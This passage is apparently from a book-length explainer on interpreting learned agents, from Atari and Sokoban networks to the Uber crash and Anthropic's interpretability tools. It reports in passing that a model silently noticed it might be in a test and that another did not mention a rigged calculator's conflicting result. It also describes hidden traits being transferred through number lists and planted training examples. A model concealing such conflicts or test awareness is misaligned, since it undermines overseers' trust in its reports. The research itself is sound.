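The result is a finite-state machine, which is always in one of a limited number of states and moves between them according to what it observes. On small artificial tasks where the researchers already knew the correct machine, the method recovered it in almost every case. They then made four versions for each Atari game, using codes of different lengths:

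| Game | Network's score | Machine's score | States | Observation symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 6–12 | 27–35 |
| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 8–11 | 27–30 |

The smallest Pong machine needed only 3 states and 10 observation symbols for a perfect score. Each symbol always led to the same state, regardless of the machine's previous state. Since each state stood for one action, the current screen alone determined the move, and Koul and colleagues concluded that the policy used no memory.

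In Bowling, by contrast, the machine had only one observation symbol, so it treated every screen the same. It played a fixed opening and then repeated a fixed loop of moves. The researchers point out that this was not obvious from watching it play. A spectator would see the ball hit the pins and assume the player was aiming.

The Breakout machines scored only about half as much as the network. After clearing the first board, a player has to press the fire button to continue. The network did this, but the machines did not, and the game timed out. The extra networks had not learned to encode that moment properly because it is so rare. As with the quitting cleaner, the two policies behaved similarly for a long time and then differed at one crucial step. An explanation of the network based on the machines would have been wrong about that step.

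In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021) found a problem with the small machines that had scored perfectly. The merging algorithm combines states that are logically interchangeable, even when they represent situations that mean quite different things to a person. One small Pong machine was correct, but its states did not correspond to anything a person could name, and four very different moments of the game all led into the same state.

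They trained new policies in the same way and left the full machines unmerged, with hundreds or thousands of states each. They simplified only the diagrams, drawing any run of states with no branches as a single arrow. This reduced the diagram of one 384-state Pong machine to a single decision point, where the machine entered one of three loops each round. The screens that led to different loops were almost identical. Which loop followed depended on a tiny difference in the ball's position, which arose because the ball starts in slightly different places in odd and even rounds.

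To test whether this choice mattered, Danesh and colleagues deleted the branches one at a time, made the machine take the most common one, and checked the score, which stayed at 21. In all seven Atari games they studied, they could remove every choice that depended on the screen without lowering the score.

This changes the 2018 interpretation of Pong, in which the earlier machine seemed to react to the screen without using memory. A policy that plays a fixed sequence of moves without looking at the screen does just as well. Both descriptions can fit the machine's play because these versions of the games have no randomness. The same moves always produce the same screens, so the screen and the number of steps played carry the same information, as the floor and the pill did in the ordinary mazes.

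The networks could still have been responding to the screen. The unpruned Pong machine chose its loop according to the ball's position, even though the choice made no difference to the score. Danesh and colleagues compare this to a driver who has two equally good routes to a shop and picks one according to whether the temperature is an odd or an even number. The temperature causes the choice, but it would be a mistake to treat it as part of the driver's strategy.

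Results were mixed in games involving chance. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart from a random start, the pruned machine had two decision points and pushed left or right mainly according to the pole's velocity, which makes sense. In Lunar Lander, pruning left one machine with 184 of its 195 decision points. In Atari games with added randomness, different plays shared few states, and the machines were hard to analyse. Danesh and colleagues could not tell whether their method was inadequate or the networks had stored many separate move sequences.

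### The crash in Tempe

An experimenter with a simulator can rewind a run and change something, but investigators of a road accident depend on what the vehicle recorded. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator in the driver's seat. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, spent over a year and a half investigating. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last ten seconds before the impact.

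From outside, an observer would have seen only that the car drove into her at about 40 miles per hour. Its radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away, and the system reported no sensor failures. But in the video from its forward cameras, she becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact, so a viewer might wrongly conclude that the car detected her too late.

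According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, the system classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from a goal typical of that class, such as following the lane for a vehicle, and from the object's earlier positions, known as its tracking history. It assigned no goal to objects in the "other" class and treated them as stationary. Whenever it changed an object's classification, it stopped using the tracking history from before the change.

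The system made these judgments about the pedestrian:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
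| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its way |

She was walking across the road the whole time. By 4.2 seconds before the impact, the system had been detecting her for 1.4 seconds, but it had just reclassified her, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. It kept the new classification for another 0.3 seconds, which gave it a short tracking history. It then predicted that she would travel up the road beside the car, based on that history and the assumption that vehicles follow their lanes. The same thing happened when it began to classify her as a bicycle.

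Besides losing the tracking history, the system never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not accounted for people who cross outside a crosswalk. If it had consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it might have predicted her path from her measured speed.

Uber's automated driving system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, but by then it could have avoided the pedestrian only by braking harder than its designers allowed. They had also programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, because they worried about false alarms. After that second, it still could not avoid a collision within the braking limit, so it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The Volvo's own emergency braking might have prevented the crash or made it less severe, but Uber had disabled it during automated driving to avoid radar interference.

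The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. A complete account of the tracker would therefore have left out much of why the pedestrian died.

Uber's test cars had travelled this route about 50,000 times before. The company had reported 37 earlier crashes and incidents in which its cars were driving themselves. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of these, and the test car hit something in only two. No one could have learned from those figures what happened to an object's tracking history when its classification changed, but an engineer who knew the rule could have worked out the danger without observing any trips.

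After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's tracking history when it reclassified the object, and so that it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. The company then ran the crash data through a version from September 2018. According to Uber, this version classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have braked in time. That is good evidence that the new software was better, but it does not show how much the tracking history mattered. The new version contained other changes, and once it had classified her correctly, it may not have reclassified her, so the tracking change may not have come into use. Running the old software with only that change would have been a better test.

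The investigators could reconstruct so much because the system had recorded its intermediate steps as well as its inputs and outputs. Uber gave them the classifications, the predicted paths, the car's movements, its planned and executed actions, and a playback of the sensor data. The investigators also knew the rules that connected these records. They could see in the log that the system had changed its classification from "vehicle" to "other", and they knew from the rule why it then predicted no movement.

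This worked because the tracker was an engineered system, not a single learned policy. People had chosen the categories, the typical goals and the rule about tracking history, and the log used the same terms. Even so, the timeline shows when "vehicle" became "bicycle" but not what in the laser signal changed the classification. If Uber had trained one network to turn sensor readings directly into steering and braking, a log of the same 5.6 seconds could have recorded every value of the network's hidden state, but it would have had no entry marked "bicycle", and there would have been no written rule about tracking history to compare the log with.

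## What researchers find when they open a trained agent

A network that learns everything from reward has no readable log like the Tempe car's, but researchers can search its internal numbers for something that does the same job. They have made unusual progress with networks that learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle game, finding numbers that mark where each box will go and weights that compute the route. These networks are therefore the most likely counterexample to the claim that nobody can explain a learned policy.

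### The game and the network

In Sokoban, a player walks around a small walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there for good, and one careless push can make a level impossible. Levels in the studies described here have four boxes, four targets and an 8 × 8 area to move in.

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It has three layers, each with a hidden state of 32 channels. A channel is a grid with one number for each square of the board. To update a square, the network multiplies the values of that square and its eight neighbours by a 3 × 3 grid of weights, called a kernel, and adds up the results. It uses the same kernel on every square. Before each move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick.

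The network learned from reward alone, without being given a model of how boxes move or a procedure for searching through possible moves. In one version, it lost 0.1 points for every step, gained 1 for putting a box on a target, lost 1 for taking a box off, and gained 10 for finishing the level.

DRC networks nevertheless behave as if they plan ahead. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) mention that the solve rate rises by 4.7% if the network gets extra time to compute by seeing the opening position ten times before it moves. This suggests planning but doesn't establish it, because a network that relied on many rules of thumb might also do better with more time.

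### Finding the plan and changing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for a plan inside the network. They counted an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

The researchers first guessed how the network would represent a plan. Because its hidden state is laid out like the board, they expected it to store two facts about each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each fact can be up, down, left, right or never.

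To check whether the network kept these facts, the researchers trained linear probes, which are very simple classifiers that each predict one fact from a network's internal numbers. Each probe took the 32 numbers at one square, computed a weighted sum of them for each of the five values, and chose the value with the highest sum. This used only 160 weights, too few for the probe to do much computation of its own. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 episodes of play and tested them on another 1,000. The probes predicted the agent's later moves far better than similar probes given only the board. Adding the neighbouring squares' numbers hardly helped, so the network seems to keep the facts about each square at that square.

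Bush and colleagues next watched the plan take shape by drawing the probes' readings as arrows on the board and following them from tick to tick. The arrows joined into paths that grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at once. Sometimes a path turned out to be blocked, and a longer one that worked replaced it. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the arrows predicted its later actions better. The pictures are examples and prove little by themselves, but they gave the researchers a definite hypothesis to test.

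A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the third step was to change the plan and see whether the agent's behaviour changed too. Each probe has a list of 32 weights for each value, for example "never". Adding that list to the 32 numbers at a square pushes the network towards representing the square that way:

new numbers at square (x, y) = old numbers at (x, y) + probe weights for the chosen value

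Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one. The agent took the short route when left alone. They added "never" along the short route and the appropriate direction at the start of the long one, and counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels in which the agent had to walk further and 200 in which it had to push a box further. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with random numbers of similar size.

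| Change to the plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's route, random numbers | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random numbers | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random results varied enormously between sets of numbers, so the baseline is rough, and the first-layer result for boxes isn't far above it. The other results are hard to explain unless the agent uses these numbers to decide where to go. Bush and colleagues also checked the network at intervals early in training and found that it began to benefit reliably from extra thinking time only once the probes could read its plans well.

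### How the network builds a route

These experiments show that the network has a plan and uses it, but not how the weights produce the plan. Taufeeque and colleagues studied that question in an already open-source DRC network. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and could read many of them directly, without a probe. For instance, a high number at a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will go right.

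| Group | What the channels represent | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | Future pushes in one direction | 20 |
| Agent movement | The agent's future steps in one direction | 10 |
| Combined path | Future movement in two or more directions | 29 |
| Next action | The agent's very next move | 8 |
| Entity | Targets, and sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No label | No pattern that the researchers could find | 21 |

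The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. Some cover roughly the next ten steps, and others cover moves up to about fifty steps away. The network needs both because two boxes may have to cross the same square in different directions. It keeps the later push in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over, then copies it to a short-term channel.

The route itself comes from what Taufeeque and colleagues call plan extension kernels. Suppose that a box is in square 2 of a straight corridor and the target is in square 7, so the box has to go right from squares 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. In simplified form, the "box right" channel fills up like this:

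| Round | Squares marked "right" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 6 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 5 and 6 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 |

The network's first layers of weights mark the squares next to the box and the target. One kernel then copies each mark a square forward, another copies it a square backward, and the two resulting chains of marks meet. Other kernels copy marks from one direction's channel to another's, which lets a route turn. These kernels have smaller weights, so the route tends to continue straight until something is in the way.

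Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The kernels that extend a route also spread these negative numbers back along it, which erases its last few squares so that a different route can replace it. In one large level, the route growing back from the target went straight on at a junction, turned a corner and hit a wall. Negative numbers spread back from the wall until the other branch at the junction became stronger, and that branch led to the box. When the researchers forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

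Taufeeque and colleagues repeated this test on cases from 512 levels. Making the negative number positive saved the neighbouring part of the plan 85.1% of the time in long-term channels but only 48.9% of the time in short-term ones. They think the second figure is low because short-term channels also use negative numbers for other purposes, such as choosing between routes. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger is left. When the researchers cut the connections between them, both routes stayed active.

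One of the smaller experiments by Taufeeque and colleagues shows why it is worth looking inside a trained agent. They started the network with two half-built routes in its hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to fill in. The network chose the longer route. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The agent seems to take whichever route connects first and most strongly, without comparing lengths. It still usually pushes a box along the shortest route, because short routes take fewer rounds to fill in. An observer who saw only this behavior, and knew that the agent loses 0.1 points for every step, would naturally say that it compares the routes and picks the shorter one.

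The explanation also let the researchers repair a fault. The network had trained only on small boards, and it failed on zigzag levels larger than 15 × 15 because the marks faded before the route was complete. Multiplying the weights that maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let it solve such levels up to 25 × 25. A larger multiplier could make the network's plans chaotic.

### How much of the network this explains

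Taufeeque and colleagues tested their labels by erasing what a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps, while letting the network refill those channels from a single observation. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Part of the difference is due to erasing more channels, but erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the solve rate by 41.3%. This suggests that the plan is mostly in the path channels, as the researchers say, although the other channels contribute something.

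They also tried to redirect the agent at 10,000 individual moves by editing channels according to their labels. Editing the box- and agent-movement channels together worked 88.1% of the time. Editing the agent-movement channels alone worked 53.2% of the time. The researchers attribute this lower rate to including moves where the agent was pushing a box, which those channels don't control. Editing the channels that hold the next action worked at least 98.9% of the time, but this is less impressive because those channels come just before the output.

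Probes from earlier work did worse, at 82.5% for boxes and 20.7% for the agent's own movement. Taufeeque and colleagues say the probes had also put weight on channels that were only correlated with the plan. A probe can therefore predict an agent's actions well even when some of the channels it relies on don't cause them.

The labels describe the channels fairly loosely. When the researchers tried to predict each channel's numbers from the board and the agent's future moves, the correlation was 66.4% for box-movement channels and about 50% for agent-movement and combined channels. They regard these as lower bounds, because the labels ignore routes that the network evaluated but did not choose. Some behaviour remains unexplained. The agent sometimes moves one box part of the way, works on another and then returns to the first, and nobody knows what determines when it switches. Moving an obstacle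 or the agent by one square can also change the plan for no apparent reason.

Training can depend heavily on its starting point, as Stein and Raidl stressed, so these findings might have been peculiar to one network. Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more networks trained from different random starting weights. They found the same kinds of channels and kernels in all four, and mostly the same competition between directions.

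Researchers can therefore explain at least some learned policies. In this case they found causes of the agent's behaviour, used them to predict failures and changed the behaviour by editing them. But the conditions were favourable. The network's whole hidden state on a 10 × 10 board is about 9,600 numbers, and its design keeps those numbers lined up with the visible board. Researchers also knew in advance what a plan in Sokoban would consist of. Access to the weights made the work possible, but they still had to work out what the weights represented, which took several papers and a manual inspection of every channel.

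### Copying the agent or doing its job

Many researchers avoid this work by training a simple model, such as a small decision tree, to imitate the agent, and then reading the simple model instead. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) covers more than 250 papers on explaining agents that learn from reward, and describes many such imitations. The finite-state machines that researchers extracted from Atari players are another example. Researchers who use any of these imitations need a way to tell whether it is good.

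Bewley (2020), in *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box*, argues that people often use the wrong test. The argument starts from a dilemma that Zhou described in 2004 for models that make one-off predictions. Let ℓ measure how far apart two answers are, and let E be the average over many inputs x:

- fidelity = 1 − E[ℓ(copy's answer to x, black box's answer to x)]
- accuracy = 1 − E[ℓ(copy's answer to x, correct answer to x)]

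Suppose a lender's model refuses someone who would have repaid. A copy built to explain the model can refuse them too, which improves its fidelity to the model, or accept them, which improves its accuracy. A copy that performs better than the original is therefore a bad explanation of it, because it hides the original's mistakes.

The problem is worse with agents. There is usually no correct action to compare with, only the total reward at the end. A small difference in one action also leads the copy into a slightly different situation, where it may differ again, until the copy and the agent face situations that have little in common. Researchers then have to decide whether to measure fidelity in the situations the agent meets, the ones the copy meets, or a set that matters for some other reason, and the results can differ depending on which they choose.

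Bewley describes a study of decision trees that imitated car-driving policies. The largest trees got more than 99.9% of actions right on data not used to train them, yet medium-sized trees were about twice as good at avoiding crashes. Even an error rate of 0.1% means about one wrong action in every thousand, and a single wrong action can cause a crash. In another study, a tree that imitated a Mario player levelled off at about 30% less reward than the original player. Adding another level of branches doubled the tree's size and made it harder to read, but did not improve its score.

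Bewley advises choosing one aim and sticking to it. Someone who wants a readable agent should train the copy to do the job well, and may then discard the black box. But if they intend to keep the black box, they should care only about how closely the copy matches it, and should not use the copy to do the job. A regulator investigating a lender's existing model is in the second position.

But even a perfect copy may work quite differently inside, as the steady and planning cleaners did. The Sokoban researchers avoided this problem by studying the network itself.

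### The same methods on a web agent

In November 2026, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues tried much the same approach on an agent built from a language model, in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a network's internal workings, as in the Sokoban research. The agent used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model with about seven billion weights, to carry out tasks on live websites. At each step it had to choose one action from a list of those available on the page.

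The model often invented an action instead of choosing one from the list. When asked to find a 2022 Tesla Model 3 on a car dealer's site, it tried to type into a search box that wasn't listed. Of the 2,071 actions the researchers collected, 32.6% were invented in this way. Usually the model had settled on a strategy, such as searching, that the page did not allow.

A linear probe could often detect that the model was about to invent an action before it had written a word. The probe scored 0.80, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one random invented action and one random valid one, it would pick out the invented one 80% of the time. Pushing the model's internal numbers along a direction that a similar probe had learned corrected 85% of the invented actions and spoiled 7% of the valid ones. In 1,000 actions with the same mix, that would correct about 277 and spoil about 47.

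So far this resembles the first and last steps in Bush and colleagues' work. But when the researchers changed the text format of the action list, the probe became much less accurate and the correction much less effective. The probe had learned something about the format along with whatever causes the inventions.

To find the mechanism, Aghzal and colleagues strengthened and weakened many combinations of the model's components, but the best combination fixed only 8.9% of the inventions. They also couldn't identify which input mattered. Scrambling the action list changed the model's choice when the list was its only source for the name of the page element. But in half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same element and could recover its name from the record of its past actions. An explanation that is correct for one step may therefore be wrong for the next.

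Aghzal and colleagues also couldn't easily set up a clean comparison. In Sokoban, a researcher can build a level with two routes and change one thing. They deleted the valid action the agent had chosen, hoping it would then invent an action, but it did so only 38% of the time. After a single different action, the agent was on a different page with a different history, so the two runs were no longer comparable.

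Aghzal and colleagues conclude that current tools can detect and steer such a decision but cannot explain how the agent makes it. Their model is much smaller than those behind the leading agents of 2026, so the exact rates may not carry over, though there is little reason to expect a larger network to be easier to trace. They also point out that the field has no benchmark for explanations of agents and no agreed standard for what a correct explanation would contain, so nobody can give a meaningful figure for the share of an agent's behaviour that current tools explain. The 85% measures how often corrections succeeded, which can happen without anyone knowing why they work.

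### What the laboratories say they can deliver

Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, where the company's interpretability team publishes its research, says of modern language models that "nobody really knows how they work internally". The team has tried to change this by tracing circuits, the chains of internal components that lead to a particular output. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic admitted that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation and that understanding each circuit took hours of human effort. An agent may take hundreds of steps and have pages of text to read at each one, so fully explaining even one run this way is infeasible.

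Researchers spent much of 2026 trying to get language models to do this work. *ADAG* (2026) groups the components of a circuit by what they respond to and what they affect, then has a language model describe each group and check the description. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) automates the most labour-intensive step, labelling the components. This could save a lot of labour, but the language model that writes the explanations is also a black box. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found that such agents can produce useful explanations, though no single model was best throughout. It also warns that on well-known circuits an agent may simply reproduce a published answer it has memorised.

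Google DeepMind's interpretability team has lowered its aims, as its leader, Neel Nanda, explained in a December 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. The team now works on safety-related problems where it can measure whether a method helps, rather than pursuing complete understanding of a model. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team's written statement, recommends trying the simplest methods first, including probes and reading the model's written reasoning (whether that reasoning is true is a separate problem). In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Nanda called probes "really simple, really boring" and said that they work. Nanda wants a portfolio of methods that each add some confidence that a system is safe. That is a reasonable aim for a safety team, but a probe that flags a problem does not supply the reason a forum would ask for.

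Anthropic's earlier tools for reading what goes on inside its models produced complicated outputs that, according to its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), "don't speak for themselves". *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a newer Anthropic method that produces ordinary sentences. One language model turns internal numbers from the model under study into a description, and a second tries to rebuild the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals.

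The rebuilt numbers account for 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. This is not the share of the model that has been explained, because it covers only the numbers at one layer and not how the model computed them. The figure was already 30% to 40% before this training, when the pair had been trained only on summaries of the text the model was reading.

The descriptions also contain false claims about the text at a substantial rate, according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. For example, a description may name a historical source that the text never mentions. Claims are more reliable when they concern general themes rather than details, or when they recur over several neighbouring words. The researchers can check these claims against the text, but they have no comparable way to check a claim about what the model believes, so they treat the descriptions as hypotheses and test them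 by other methods.

In one test, researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and a circuit trace supported this. In another test, they changed the planned rhyme in a description from "rabbit" to "mouse" and fed the difference back into the model. This changed the model's rhyme only about half the time.

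A second tool from Anthropic, the Jacobian lens, lists the words that a model's internal numbers make it more likely to produce, either immediately or later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which the company published in July 2026, reports that the lens can show that a model has detected a bug in code or signs that it may be in a test, even if its output mentions neither. But the lens cannot read most of what the model represents. When researchers suppress the part it can read, the model still writes fluently but struggles with more complex reasoning. The researchers say that the lens captures even this part only approximately and incompletely. In its basic form, it also misses any concept that has no single entry in the model's vocabulary.

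These tools have nevertheless helped explain some real faults. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the word to "champagne". It seemed to keep treating the user as a native Russian speaker. The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. They later found such examples in data the company already had, where nobody had known to look for them.

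## Why publishing the data does not explain the behaviour

If Anthropic had published all its training data, outsiders would have been no more likely than the company to spot the examples that may have caused the Russian replies. People still often demand that AI developers publish their data, and both the European Union and California now require a limited version of this.

People use "data transparency" for two separate demands. One is that organisations tell people which personal data they hold about them, and the other is that developers publish the data they train a model on. If a bank refuses a customer a loan, seeing her file may show her what the bank knew about her, while the training data might show where the bank's model got the rule it applied.

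### From collecting data to making decisions

Koops (2013), in *On decision transparency*, argued that European data protection law paid too much attention to how organisations collect and process data and too little to what they decide. Koops, a privacy scholar, was writing about the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the EU has since replaced, and found six faults in it:

- It covered only data about identifiable people, but profiling can harm people without using such data.
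- It told organisations to state a purpose and keep to it, but they kept finding new uses for what they had.
- It told them to collect as little as possible, yet a report for the Dutch data protection authority estimated that the average citizen was in 250 to 500 databases.
- It relied on supervisors who often lacked the powers or the staff to do the job.
- It relied on people to read privacy policies and ask for their data, which they seldom did. Koops admitted to having no idea what those hundreds of databases contained.
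- It let people correct a misspelled name, but gave them little help against a wrong inference from data taken out of context.

Koops borrowed a distinction from David Heald, who writes on transparency in government. Transparency is nominal if information is merely available, and effective if someone can understand and use it. A privacy policy that lawyers write for other lawyers provides only nominal transparency. Koops thought that nearly all the transparency the law provided was nominal, and that it covered how data was processed but hardly ever the outcome.

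Koops proposed two remedies. People could make themselves harder to profile, for instance by burying true data among misleading data. Organisations, meanwhile, should have to make individual decisions visible afterwards to someone able to understand them, who might be an auditor or a consumer group if the person affected could not. Koops worked through three cases:

- **Targeted advertising.** Each advertisement would carry a flag, and clicking on it would show which data had triggered the advertisement.
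- **A street-trading licence.** A city refuses to let a Greek restaurant owner sell food outdoors during a head of state's visit, because its risk assessment has marked him as a security risk. The city should work back from the refusal to the data behind it. If that turns out to be a drug conviction from twenty years ago, he can argue that it has no bearing on the visitor's safety.
- **Number-plate cameras.** Police may stop a driver repeatedly because of old camera records, without anyone having made a clear decision about her. Koops suggested tagging each record so that others could follow it from one police database to the next, along with independent audits.

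The restaurant owner would learn more from this than from a list of the databases he appears in. But Koops conceded that the city might be unable to trace the refusal if "advanced self-learning algorithms" had combined many factors, and suggested periodic audits of the system for such cases. Audits would show how the system treats various types of data in general, but may not show why it marked him. Focusing on the decision is an improvement, and European law has since moved some way towards a right to have such decisions explained, but someone still has to find the reason for a decision before they can explain it.

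### From training data to behaviour

One place to look for the reason is the data that the system learned from. The case against expecting to find it there has four premises:

1. No one can read the data.
2. Behaviour depends on combinations of examples, not on single records.
3. Decisions use inferred traits that nobody supplied.
4. An agent that learns by acting generates much of its own data.

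These are reasons to think that publishing the data would not be enough, while de Laat's objections, such as the loss of privacy, are reasons not to publish it.

Suppose a developer publishes ten trillion tokens of text, where a token is a word or part of one. At 0.75 words per token and 250 words a minute, one person reading nonstop would need about 57,000 years to finish. Computers can search text on this scale, and *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does so. Starting from each word of a model's answer, the tool finds the longest passage that also appears word for word in the training data, then drops any match that lies inside a longer one (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). For a short biography of Celine Dion, the matches include the phrases that give her date and place of birth.

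Searching the training data for matching text is a good way to find out whether a model has copied something, but it works less well once the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code whose names had been changed. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens but fell far behind a rival method on snippets longer than 15, because every changed name broke the match. People also have to know what to search for, which nobody at Anthropic did.

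A small example illustrates the premise about combinations. Suppose a lender's records contain equal numbers of young renters, older renters, young homeowners and older homeowners. The young renters and older homeowners repaid their loans, and the other two groups did not. A model can learn this pattern, although no single record contains it and neither age nor housing alone predicts repayment. A statistician would find the pattern at once in two columns, but 1,000 yes-or-no columns contain about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three to check. Text is harder still. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) points out that a generated passage may mix facts, style and structure in a way that matches no single training example.

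Sometimes, however, a handful of records does explain the behaviour, provided that someone finds them. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that networks can memorise private records and pick up a vulnerability from a few examples that an attacker has planted.

But even someone who knew every pattern in the data would not know which ones the network had learned. For example, Déletang and colleagues trained their narrower agent in mazes that fitted a rule about the pill and a rule about the floor equally well, so no one could tell from the complete training data which rule the agent had learned.

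Koops noted that more data are now created about people than by them. A shop may infer that a customer is pregnant, or a lender that an applicant is about to divorce, without either person having told anyone. Organisations can disclose these inferences when they are stored as entries in a database. Koops gives the example of Amazon, which let customers see the past purchases behind its book recommendations and remove the ones that were gifts. But a learned network may estimate someone's ethnicity while making a credit decision without anyone having labelled the numbers that hold the estimate, so its owner may not know there is anything to disclose.

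The last premise applies to agents that learn by reward. The Sokoban networks, for instance, were given levels but no recorded games, and learned from games they played themselves. A developer could still record and publish every game. For policies that learn by imitation, *GUILD* (2026) even calculates backwards through the training process to estimate how much each recorded run contributed. But when an agent learns by reward, the record is partly a product of the policy it is supposed to explain. If the agent learned a habit from a certain position, we still have to explain why it kept getting into that position, and that depends on an earlier version of the same policy.

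### A preference for wolves in lists of numbers

Most of these difficulties grow with the size of the data, so one might hope that a small dataset would explain itself. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem to have nothing to do with it. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, studied it in models that anyone can download. The procedure was as follows:

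1. They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, until they had 10,000 valid ones.
3. They trained a "student" on those answers. The student started as the same model as the teacher, but never saw the instruction about the animal.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal in 50 different ways, 100 times each.

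Anyone who read all 10,000 training examples would have found only numbers. Yet when the teacher model favoured wolves, the share of the student's answers containing "wolf" rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in the best version of the standard set-up.

*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports that Schrodi and colleagues traced the transfer of the preference to the rare positions in the lists where teachers with different traits would write different numbers. Hiding those positions from the student mostly removed the effect. Nobody can identify them by reading the lists, because finding them requires comparing what different teachers would have written. The transfer also requires the student and teacher to share a base model, so the same lists can change one network and leave another unchanged.

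Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. They had used LoRA, a common method that keeps a network's weights fixed and trains a small add-on to them. The effect weakened or vanished when the add-on was too small or too large, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the opening instruction that identifies the model. The student that named wolves 50.4% of the time had trained with the line that introduces it as Qwen. Without that line, it named wolves only 12.9% of the time. Students never acquired a preference for dolphins, and Llama 3.1, another open model, did not show the effect at all. Cloud and colleagues had found stronger and more consistent effects in OpenAI's models, but the company does not disclose how its training service works, so outsiders cannot tell whether the same explanation applies.

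This fragility makes subliminal learning less worrying, but it strengthens the case against relying on data to explain behaviour. Training on the same lists of numbers produced a student model that liked wolves or one that didn't, depending on the size of an add-on, so someone with only the lists could not have said which it would be.

The trait is still in the data in some sense. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* mentions researchers who recovered a teacher's trait from its output through an automated search for a suitable prompt. It also describes a way to identify the trait from the change in the student's weights, without the data. Several other defences work only if the defender already knows which trait to look for, as *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) notes. Even knowing the teacher's trait may not be enough, because *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*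 (2026) found that a student can acquire a related trait, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own.

### Bad advice about cars

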